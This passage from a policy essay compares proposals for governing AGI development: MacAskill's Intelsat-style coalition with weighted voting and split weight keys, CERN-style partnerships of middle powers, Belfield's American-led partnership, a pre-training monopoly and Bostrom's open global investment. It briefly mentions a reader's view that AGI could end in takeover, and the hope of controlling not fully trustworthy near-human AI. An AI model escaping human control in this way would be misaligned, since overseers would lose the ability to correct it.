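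American negotiators expected the Soviet Union to stall and poorer countries to demand one vote each, so they left out the UN and the developing countries. European governments considered a rival network, realized they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists 11 signatories when the agreement took effect on August 20, 1964, including the United States, Japan and the Vatican. Developing countries joined later, and UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964) lists Algeria, Ethiopia and Indonesia among its dozens of parties.

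Members put up capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information, and they could own the ground stations on their territory. Their companies could also win contracts if they matched other bidders on price and quality.

Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico helped the United States reach 60.1 percent. Later members could never hold more than 17 percent between them, and each newcomer shrank the founders' shares in proportion. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent. (Shrinking 60.1 by 17 percent gives 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.)

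Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the budget, charges and launches, needed more than a bare majority. If members couldn't agree unanimously, approval required the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European government had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points. Europe could no longer block those decisions, but the United States still needed some allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

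The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent. Talks on permanent terms began that year. Besides the 40 percent cap, the 1973 agreements took management of the system away from COMSAT over a six-year transition, gave every country one vote in a new assembly, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted more than a decade. Domestic and then regional networks took some of its business, and in the 1990s undersea fiber-optic cables took its telephone traffic between fixed points. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules barred price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich governments lost interest, especially after the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

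So a country with a big technological lead did once choose partners and later accept a smaller share of control. But everyone negotiating in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans agreed to poor terms partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later.

### The design for AGI

MacAskill set out his own plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong but includes them to give people something specific to criticize. His definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one because the AI must also work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AI had met this definition.

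The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it more likely that China will join. Any other country could buy in later, including Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei", and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion. Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

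| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half in equal shares and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, and training would be supervised to check that the models could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill summarizes this as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, though the treaty text is closer to a licensing rule. The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so companies could keep building a wide range of ordinary models. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

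The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its AI and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

It would also encrypt the model weights and split the key among the founders, so that nobody could read the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the key would be the value at zero of a curve (a polynomial of degree five), and each founder would hold one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key, so five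 founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about it.

This protects a stored copy better than one in use. To run the model, the project has to decrypt the weights inside a data center, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. The kill switches are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centers once AGI exists, but American soldiers might disconnect them first. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill says the United States might not accept the switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. In a dispute, the allies could then shrink the project but not stop it.

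Countries that never joined could still be in good standing if they didn't attack members or train above the limit without permission. They would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut non-members that broke these conditions out of AI-related trade, which is milder than the pressure MAGIC would need to put on outsiders.

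The free share would be worth having. If every country were in good standing, Nigeria would hold about 0.17 percent of the equity. If the project one day earned $10 trillion a year, Nigeria's share would be about $70 a year per Nigerian. The American share would be about $15,000 a year per American, though the United States would have put up most of the money.

### What 52 percent decides

Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) traces the trouble with such rules to one design problem, how to let a group decide efficiently while protecting its members' legitimate interests. MacAskill's answer is to protect those interests on a few decisions and favor efficiency on the rest. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that giving other countries influence over a fairly small number of decisions would secure most of the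 benefits of an international project.

The United States, with 52 percent of the vote, could double the budget even if every other member objected. Budgets aren't on the draft's list of major decisions, so they need only a simple majority. The same is true of prices, hiring and when to start a training run, unless the project's safety policy sets a different rule. Adopting that policy would take a two-thirds vote.

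The draft also requires two-thirds of the vote to choose the company that builds the AI, deploy a model, release its weights, give intellectual property to companies, exclude a would-be member, judge a country's standing, enforce the rules or amend the treaty. Setting limits on the AI's principles requires the same majority. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, so a president who wanted AI loyal to himself would seem to need allied votes.

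Whether he really would depends on how the project counts votes. Companies that buy equity get none, and countries in good standing may not either, since the draft lists influence as a benefit of membership. If equity without votes drops out of the total, the American share grows:

| Equity that carries votes | Total points | American share | Points needed from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
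| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Founders' equity, plus the 23 points if countries buy them all | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' and good-standing equity, if companies buy the 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' equity only, before anyone else buys | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the United States could make every major decision alone. It would keep that power until other countries held more than 26 voting points, and the other founders have only 15. The project might start in the last case.

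MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need five allies, and any four members could block a decision. The treaty text leaves this condition out, perhaps by accident, though the condition matters more than the 52 percent. Intelsat's formula, which required the American votes plus a fixed number of points from others, would also have worked whatever happened to the total.

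The others would hold at most 48 percent of the vote, so they could not pass anything without the United States, including an amendment to reduce its share. The draft also has no rule on who decides whether a question counts as major. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a two-thirds vote of Intelsat's later board could overrule its chairman on a similar question. Without such a rule, the United States might be able to use its 52 percent to decide which questions are major.

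MacAskill would answer that the realistic alternative is 100 percent US control. He thinks that without an international project, the United States would most likely dominate, whether a company or the government builds the AI, and that it wouldn't accept less control than the Intelsat model would give it. There is some evidence for the last claim, since the United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after other countries refused it weighted voting.

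He also lists what would persuade the United States to join. Its allies would share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, or to supply China instead. He says these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. Those light demands make the plan more feasible, but they also mean it does little to restrain Washington outside the short list of major decisions.

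### The first AGI project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar explain why an AGI project's voting rules matter: the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having voted for one. If people can make AI follow instructions, that project has to decide whose instructions have the last word, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board may control systems that can automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether to give any of this power back.

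They don't claim this is certain, since it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. They think a private company is least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over. They think a coalition is somewhat more likely to end up there than a single government, because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer rivals able to stop it. So a multinational project makes a world government a little more likely and, they hope, much better.

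Their reason for hope is a calculation. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20 percent. If n leaders would have to conspire, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent for four countries.

The value of n depends on the voting rule. If six founders must agree, the risk is about 1 in 16,000. If a simple majority can decide, n is 1 and the risk returns to 20 percent. Under the draft treaty's two-thirds rule, n is also 1 whenever the United States holds two-thirds of the votes. Leaders are also not independent of each other. If there were a 3 percent chance of a war or panic that pushed all of them in the same direction, requiring more signatures could not reduce the risk below 3 percent.

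A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of the note, thought that even obedient AGI would end in AI takeover, because the people in charge could raise themselves to its level of intelligence. The reader thought humans would stay in charge only if the AGI showed governments how to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. If this is right, who joins the project matters much less than whether it builds AGI at all.

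### How much time the monopoly buys

The main survival argument for the coalition is that it could slow down at the dangerous stage. MacAskill thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He expects much more safety work to get done once AI systems can do the research themselves, so he wants as much time as possible after that point. He thinks people could control these systems or pay them while they were near human level, even if they weren't perfectly trustworthy.

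The larger training runs would provide some of this time. If a rival's biggest run grows fourfold each year, a coalition whose runs are three times as large would be about nine and a half months ahead in compute, and one whose runs are ten times as large would be about 20 months ahead. In Gan's model, a 12-month delay removed a little over a third of the danger, so a lead of this size would help a lot but, if his pessimistic starting point is right, would still be far from enough.

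The same spending would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill says he would accept that in exchange for being able to stop and start. But the draft doesn't make the next training run a major decision. An American president afraid of China could order it with 52 percent of the votes, and the allies could object only if the safety policy covered the case. Making each large run a major decision would let a cautious coalition block one, but four allies or a deadlock could also delay the project while a rival caught up.

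The other weakness is that China isn't a founder. MacAskill would invite it to join, but he assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. He lists the lower chance of including China, and the racing or conflict that could follow, as a disadvantage compared with a project led by the UN. Good terms for outsiders might reduce the danger, and cutting off chip supplies could slow a Chinese project. But a government that believed the world-government argument would be unlikely to give up AGI in return for a share of the profits and a promise.

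### The people without a vote

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

The plan does better than an American project on Buchanan and Keohane's test of authorization, since nine democracies would have consented to it and others could join. But consent from other democracies, such as France, India and Brazil, would mean less, because they could only accept terms others had written or go without.

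MacAskill and Hadshar also make an argument they know is controversial. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about tenfold, so they think the first step gains far more of the moral diversity that a good future needs. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to run their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

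Counting in multiples is a poor way to measure who has been wronged, though it may be reasonable for diversity of opinion, since the ten-thousandth person consulted adds less than the tenth. About 7.4 billion people would live under a power that their governments had no founding say in, and each of them would have the same complaint. The survey gives a reason to keep authoritarian governments from controlling the project, but not to deny founding votes to democracies whose voters gave worrying answers.

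Outsiders would do worst by the standard of domination. The project would promise to respect their sovereignty, but they could not enforce that promise once it had superintelligence. Members would be better protected, at least while the kill switches worked. MacAskill and Hadshar want votes to stay fixed, because a country could otherwise seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. They admit that fixed votes could become badly out of proportion over time, which is one reason they want the arrangement to be temporary.

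### Would a temporary monopoly end?

The draft requires permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. If the expert committee recognized AGI in 2032, the deadline would be 2037. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will design a better world government after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

Intelsat's interim terms did end, which is encouraging, but they ended while American dominance was shrinking and rivals could launch satellites or lay cables. AGI could reverse both conditions. The United States might be much stronger after five years, and the training limit would keep competitors out. The Forethought report on Intelsat acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance is growing. Superintelligence might also arrive within months of AGI, so the talks could take place long after the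 decisive moment.

The International Monetary Fund is a less encouraging precedent. Changing members' quotas there takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States alone can block a change. Forethought's rough review concludes that the United States now has too many votes and China and Europe too few, and that the 85 percent rule keeps this from changing. An American government with 52 percent of the votes in an AGI project would have a similar veto over amendments and a strong incentive to use it.

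The draft doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline, so the interim terms would presumably continue. A stricter treaty could make the training limit lapse unless two-thirds of the founders renewed it, which would give the United States a reason to negotiate, since it could lose its monopoly. That would improve legitimacy but put survival at more risk. If the talks failed, the limit would end and the race would restart with far more capable systems, so a careful government might prefer to keep an unfair monopoly. Requiring the talks before AGI, while the allies could still withhold chips, would avoid some of the conflict between legitimacy and survival.

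### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options. Compared with well-regulated private development, the alternative that worries him most, he thinks his project would probably face less racing, have more time to deal with AI that has the wrong goals, and protect its weights better. His concerns about the project are that someone could abuse the concentrated power, that there would be less innovation, that decisions could be slow or incompetent, and that the arrangement would be very unusual.

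MacAskill has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would produce a fairly muted acceleration, and that companies would solve the problem of making AI behave as intended for ordinary commercial reasons. With a muted acceleration, the first AGI project probably wouldn't become a world government, so it would matter less who sat on its board. If commercial incentives are enough to make AI safe, the world has less need for the extra time a monopoly would provide. The Forethought introduction says the group doesn't currently plan to take most of this research further. MacAskill published it partly in case some event suddenly made governments want such a project, since they might then have little time to design one.

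## Multinational projects without a monopoly

The Baruch Plan, MAGIC and MacAskill's coalition all depend on the power to stop competitors, which countries like France, Canada and South Korea don't have. Those countries could still build an AI project together without stopping anyone else, which would avoid most of the objections to a ban. It is less clear that this would make anyone safer, because it would add one more organization trying to build frontier AI.

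### Why middle powers want their own project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan of this kind. Signed by 29 people, including Yoshua Bengio, it proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with plenty of researchers, data and computing power, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The memo doesn't list members, but Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, an interview with one of its writers, gives Britain as an example.

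Abecassis and colleagues think these countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI is dependent, because the supplier could copy its data, withhold the best models or cut off the service. A country that limits its use of AI to avoid this may fall behind economically and militarily. Free models that anyone can download solve only part of the problem, because they usually trail the best ones and some licenses restrict military use. Abecassis and colleagues also expect governments to stop companies from releasing model weights once the models become dangerous enough.

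Governments that depend on foreign AI are subject to what Pettit calls domination. A finance ministry that runs its tax office on a foreign model has a reason not to offend the supplier's government, even if nobody ever threatens it. The ministry's citizens are even worse off, because they can't opt out of the tax office the way a business can change suppliers. A shared project would give its members an alternative to the foreign supplier. This is a good argument by the legitimacy standard, but it has little to do with whether humanity survives.

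### What the members would pool

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion post on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. The cost of writing is the same however many people read the book, so twenty countries could split that cost and each pay for their own copies.

Abecassis and colleagues project that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, which would buy roughly one such cluster. But a leading company trains several models and runs many failed experiments, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are not annual budgets. They also cite much higher forecasts, including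 Aschenbrenner's that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. If his forecast is closer, the partnership probably couldn't keep up by spending.

It would also start far behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the memo, while China had 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to supply more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU has launched a call for up to seven gigafactories (Koukoulopoulos 2026, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*). The plan was still at the call stage in September 2026, so 2027 looks optimistic.

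The chips would be American too. Abecassis and colleagues say in a note that the plan assumes continued access to them, and that reducing this dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking. The American government could therefore block chip exports to stop a project designed to escape its control.

The partnership would have a better chance of attracting people. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago, so it indicates how many might feel some pull toward home, not how many would return. The partnership would offer them good salaries, large computers and work they could be proud of. Members would also share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it.

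Abecassis and colleagues would bet on new methods and reliability rather than try to match American spending. Hospitals and banks need reliability before they can trust AI with important work. The group points to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. They also argue that a partnership that never caught up would still leave its members with trained people, good data and useful computers. That is true, but it wouldn't end their dependency, as the memo acknowledges.

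### What carries over from CERN

The Blueprint leaves most questions of control to the founding members. Governments would oversee the project and its managers would run it day to day, with a few central laboratories and shared rights to the results. The Blueprint sets no voting rule and lets the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. MAGIC has a similar gap, but it matters less in the Blueprint because a country that disliked the partnership's decisions could leave and buy its AI elsewhere.

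The usual model for a shared laboratory is CERN, the particle physics center that European countries founded near Geneva in 1954, but calls for a "CERN for AI" range from a computing service for scientists to something close to a single project. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, wants a publicly funded frontier AI system that researchers could use for free. He says it couldn't stop companies from doing science, but it would give scientists an independent alternative. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a pan-European research center to restore the continent's technological sovereignty. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complain that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on science and academia. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, propose an institution that would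 build general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its members would include EU countries and probably Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, goes furthest in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to gradually merge their work into one project, so far ahead of everyone else that it could take its time on safety.

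CERN's way of sharing costs would suit AI well. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, and together they can afford machines that none of them could build alone. Its rules on openness wouldn't carry over, because a laboratory with powerful AI would have to keep its model weights secret. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, which is easy when rivals can't do much harm with a discovery. Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with CERN to find the Higgs boson and lost little more than prestige when CERN found it first.

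CERN also gives each member country one vote. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead give a larger say to countries that invest more, and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The board would consist of political representatives who could replace the director but wouldn't manage daily work. They think AI is too political for a board of scientists, and that governments would try to influence such a board behind the scenes anyway. The institution would publish its early models, license riskier ones to approved firms, and run the most dangerous ones itself. No outside body would formally oversee the board, but voters could at least remove the governments that appointed its members, which is more control than the public has over an AI company.

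### Does it add one more runner?

Neither the Blueprint nor the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would stop any existing developer. In the urn calculation, where each developer carries an independent 5 percent risk, adding a fifth developer raises the total risk from 18.5 to 22.6 percent. The effect on racing depends on how good the new project is. A laboratory two years behind would hardly affect the leaders' decisions. Abecassis and colleagues want theirs to "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier", and a laboratory that did so would give the leaders another reason to hurry. The memo also urges governments to act quickly before the window closes, and participants in a race all believe they must do the same.

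Supporters can reply that the new project would make other developers safer. Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible project to attract researchers who dislike secretive companies, so the companies would have to behave better to keep their staff. Petropoulos and colleagues also hope the project would set an example that starts a "race to the top". A project with no shareholders could spend more on safety and would have less reason to hide what it learned.

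In the earlier example about discovering a reliable way to control AI, a fifth developer lowers the chance that nobody finds one from 13 to 8 percent. That improvement is about as large as the increase in catastrophe risk, but it helps only if the discovery spreads in time. Governments could also get much of this benefit without building a competitor, by funding safety research and requiring companies to let outside scientists study their best models. Brundage notes that scientists outside the companies mostly have to study open models that are somewhat behind the best ones.

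With frontier AI of their own, members of a shared project could also resist rules written only by the United States and China, like those a two-country council could impose under the Scher draft. The companion post argues that such a counterweight needn't be hostile, citing the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which American laboratories work with foreign ones on very large scientific models. A third power would also make it harder for any one government to dominate the rest.

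It is more doubtful that a counterweight reduces racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model, going from four teams to five does no harm if enmity falls by a fifth. Many countries might fear a victory by the partnership less than one by the United States or China. But the race is mostly between American companies and between the two superpowers, and the partnership would give neither set of rivals much reason to trust each other more.

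The project might be most useful as a place to continue the work safely if other developers stopped. OpenAI's Charter promised to assist a careful project that was close to AGI, and a project that answered to many governments would be a better candidate for that help than a rival company. Governments might also agree to halt private development more readily if a public laboratory could continue the useful work. This is a reason to have the laboratory ready, but the plan depends on somebody else stopping the leading companies, which won't stand aside for a project that trails them. If governments forced them to, the project would become the exempt laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

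### An American-led partnership that could absorb its rivals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a project that would begin without a monopoly and might end with one. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the main AI and chip companies. He thinks CERN is a misleading model because advanced AI has military uses, and that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and paying allies. The partnership would have five stages:

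1. **Agreement.** Governments commit money, choose company partners and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a cluster, probably in the United States, and trains one frontier model under strict safety and security rules. Members use the model over the internet or through licensed organizations that hold copies.
3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and decide every year or two whether to continue, much as CERN has built one accelerator after another.
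4. **Folding in.** The remaining private and national developers join. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Companies that stay out can train smaller models or build on the partnership's.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** China doesn't join, but the partnership shares some information with it and may accept inspections.

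Until the fourth stage, the partnership could be another competitor. Suppose it competes with four companies, each developer carries an independent 5 percent risk, and a completed merger leaves only one developer. Starting the partnership then lowers the total risk only if the chance of completing the merger is above about 23 percent. If governments lost interest after the pilot, they would have slightly raised the total risk. Belfield wants the pilot to work with the companies instead of competing with them, which would make it safer. But he expects his institutions to take years or decades to build, which gives governments a lot of time to lose interest.

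Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a project run by one country, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private | One country | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
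| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are his own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus. His best argument for the safety ranking is that a president would have to explain plans to allies and companies before acting, which would make it harder to act recklessly or hide training runs. He also thinks China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a group than from one government. But the plan relies on a clear lead over China, and Katzke and Futerman argue that such a lead might itself provoke an attack.

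The top rank for legitimacy is harder to defend. Belfield bases it on the participation of several democratically accountable governments, but he expects the American government to make the decisions. The allies could object or withdraw, but probably not vote, because he thinks the United States would reject any rule that risked deadlock or defeat. The Intelsat design would give them considerably more control. A threat to leave would have some force, since the Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking machines and chips, but the computers would probably be in the United States under American guard.

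Belfield also considers a project, much like the Blueprint, that allies might build without the United States. He treats it mainly as a bargaining threat, and a weak one, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Even so, a working partnership of middle powers might get its members better terms in an American-led project.

### Where safety and legitimacy pull apart

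In the fourth stage, Belfield says, the number of Western frontier projects might fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He calls this an additional concentration of power. A single project could leave companies less free to experiment, impose one approach to training on everybody, and be more bureaucratic than a market. He would want strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He weighs these drawbacks against better security, less pressure to cut corners, and more legitimacy than companies have. He adds that rising costs have already left only a handful of companies at the frontier. He doesn't claim to have settled the question.

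The change is larger than the point about rising costs suggests. Going from four developers to one would leave customers without a choice and an engineer who resigns in protest with nowhere else to work. Belfield's final comparison is also with "a single corporate or national project", which leaves out the option Davidson and Hadshar prefer, several regulated companies.

Most of the safety benefit comes from the fourth stage, because the last merger matters most in the race models, though a serious Chinese program would still leave two competitors. Before that stage, the partnership needs consent only from the countries and companies that join it. Afterward it also controls what everyone else can build, so it must meet the higher standard that applies to coercive institutions.

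Belfield says the partnership would rely on allocating chips rather than "banning" private developers. A company might get around preferential sales by buying more of the older chips, but it couldn't easily get around exclusive sales that continued through several generations. Those sales would exclude a start-up about as much as a law against using the chips. The chip method may be less legitimate than a ban, because a ban would normally need a law that legislators debated and judges could review, while an exclusive supply deal might need only a contract. Legislatures could reduce this problem by voting separately on the fourth stage, and allies could demand voting rights in the project before agreeing to it.

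Brundage proposes "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities" to keep the safety benefit without concentrating power. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept, and the biggest decisions would need approval from a wide range of people. This would make one project much more accountable, but only while it obeyed the rules, which is the problem Davidson and Hadshar raised about any single project. Brundage also warns that a country or company with a secret project could use its votes to slow the shared project while its own caught up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no project of their own to protect.

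## Partial centralization: one project for pre-training only, or companies open to the world's investors

Brundage would put frontier development in one project and spread out the decisions about it. Other proposals would centralize less of the work. One would give a single body a monopoly on the first stage of training and leave the rest to competing companies. Another would keep development in companies, perhaps only one, but let people and governments anywhere buy a share.

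### A monopoly on the first stage

Developers build a model in stages. In *pre-training*, they run an enormous amount of text, code and other data through it and adjust its weights whenever it mispredicts what comes next. In *post-training*, they teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and work through long problems, partly by rewarding good answers. Then they add *scaffolding*, software that lets the model search the web, run programs or work on one task for hours. Running the finished model, called *inference*, also takes compute.

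A comment in the online discussion of Forethought's essay on a single Western project proposes a "Pre-Training Project". It would do all the pre-training, check the models for catastrophic risks, and do only the post-training needed for those two jobs. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, add scaffolding, sell access and test for dangers in particular uses. The project couldn't sell anything to the public, so it couldn't exploit customers, and it couldn't use its AI or its profits to influence politics.

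Nobody outside the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so Western companies could no longer race each other to build a bigger base model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. A race with China could continue. The comment admits that someone still has to work out whether the limits on the project's power would hold.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement without the ban, in which middle powers would pool pre-training as shared infrastructure. This would not change any existing AI race.

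### What the companies could still race over

DeepSeek has shown how much a model can improve after pre-training. Its V3 and R1 models, released within a month of each other around the start of 2025, share a pre-trained base. V3 solved about 39 percent of the problems in a hard American high-school math competition. R1, which had far more training by trial and error, solved about 80 percent. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of that extra training at about $300,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. Companies have since spent much more on this stage. In July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute on Grok 4 after pre-training as during it.

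A better base model still improves everything built on it, so a monopoly on pre-training would matter. But it would control less of the race than it would have a few years ago. If the project stopped scaling up because it had found something alarming, the companies could keep making the last base model more capable, use more compute on each answer, and run thousands of copies together. Each would have the usual reasons to skimp on safety.

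Under the proposal, the project would check whether post-training techniques were safe. But companies constantly invent new techniques, so the project would have to approve each one before use, or limit how much compute companies could spend on post-training, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. Either rule would help with safety and leave the companies less to compete on.

AI that does AI research is a harder problem. The proposal lets the project post-train its own research agents, presumably because pre-training would be slow without them. If those agents became good enough to automate the work, the project, which has no customers, would have the best AI researchers in the world. The companies might also turn the same base model into research agents, and the race would then resume in AI research, where Chan and colleagues fear it most.

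### Would the project stay within its limits?

A project with a narrow mandate is easier to police. If it may not sell products, an inspector who finds it selling one doesn't have to judge whether the product is harmful. A ban on lobbying would be harder to enforce, but lobbying by a body with no sales staff or advertising budget would at least be easy to notice.

These rules stop the project from abusing its monopoly but do much less to stop a coup. A president or director who wanted a private army of AI advisers would need only the base model, some post-training and a few loyal engineers, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that post-training can be cheap. The project would also still have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues whenever it held an unreleased model. By Forethought's definition, a country with one pre-training project has fully centralized, whatever happens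 after pre-training.

Giving companies the models creates another difficulty. If every company gets a copy of the weights, a thief could steal them from at least six places. If the project keeps the weights and lets companies work on them remotely, it can see what they are doing and cut any of them off. It could also decide which company wins the market by giving that company a new model a few months early.

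The market might not stay competitive anyway. In another exchange under the essay, a reader imagined that setting up an AI service costs $10 million. A company alone in the market would earn $100 million, but if several entered, competition would drive prices down to the cost of inference and each would lose its $10 million. The reader didn't think this would keep companies from selling in practice. The risk is greater for companies that all start with the same base model, because their products would be more alike. Unless they specialized in different things, the market might soon shrink from six sellers to two.

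Even so, this design would leave customers freer than a full monopoly would. But it would reduce the danger from racing less than full centralization would, and the reduction would shrink as more progress comes after pre-training.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes an arrangement that he says is "basically the status quo", or rather something the status quo roughly approximates. Companies develop AGI, and five things surround them:

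- People and institutions from many countries can buy shares.
- Legal and practical protections make it hard for a government to seize the company.
- The company has stronger internal governance than an ordinary large corporation.
- The host government sets rules for responsible development, perhaps as a partner in the company.
- Countries add international agreements as far as they want and can manage.

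Bostrom doesn't claim much conviction about the model. He wants it worked out so that people can compare it with other models, and he thinks it may be most useful as a reason not to nationalize the companies. He means it for the years before full superintelligence, after which governance might need to change completely.

Bostrom describes two versions. In OGI-N, several companies compete, while in OGI-1 the government helps one company, which he calls AGI Corp, get far ahead. The government could subsidize AGI Corp, restrict rivals' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy them. It could also make frontier development illegal without a license and issue only one. OGI-1 is therefore a single project with exclusivity, and it differs from Aschenbrenner's mainly in who owns it. Bostrom doesn't favor either version. He says the choice depends on whether AGI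 is another general-purpose technology, for which competition is usually good, or something so dangerous that the leader needs room to pause.

Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy into AGI Corp, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent per country. Votes would depend on the class of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but Class B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C reserved for founders and other key parties.

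These numbers matter more than he suggests. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have about 91 percent of the votes. He says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but companies usually create such classes to keep control with a few people, as Anthropic did when it listed its shares. Public investors can now buy part of Anthropic, so in that respect it is closer to the model than it was in 2025.

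### Can the host country promise not to take it?

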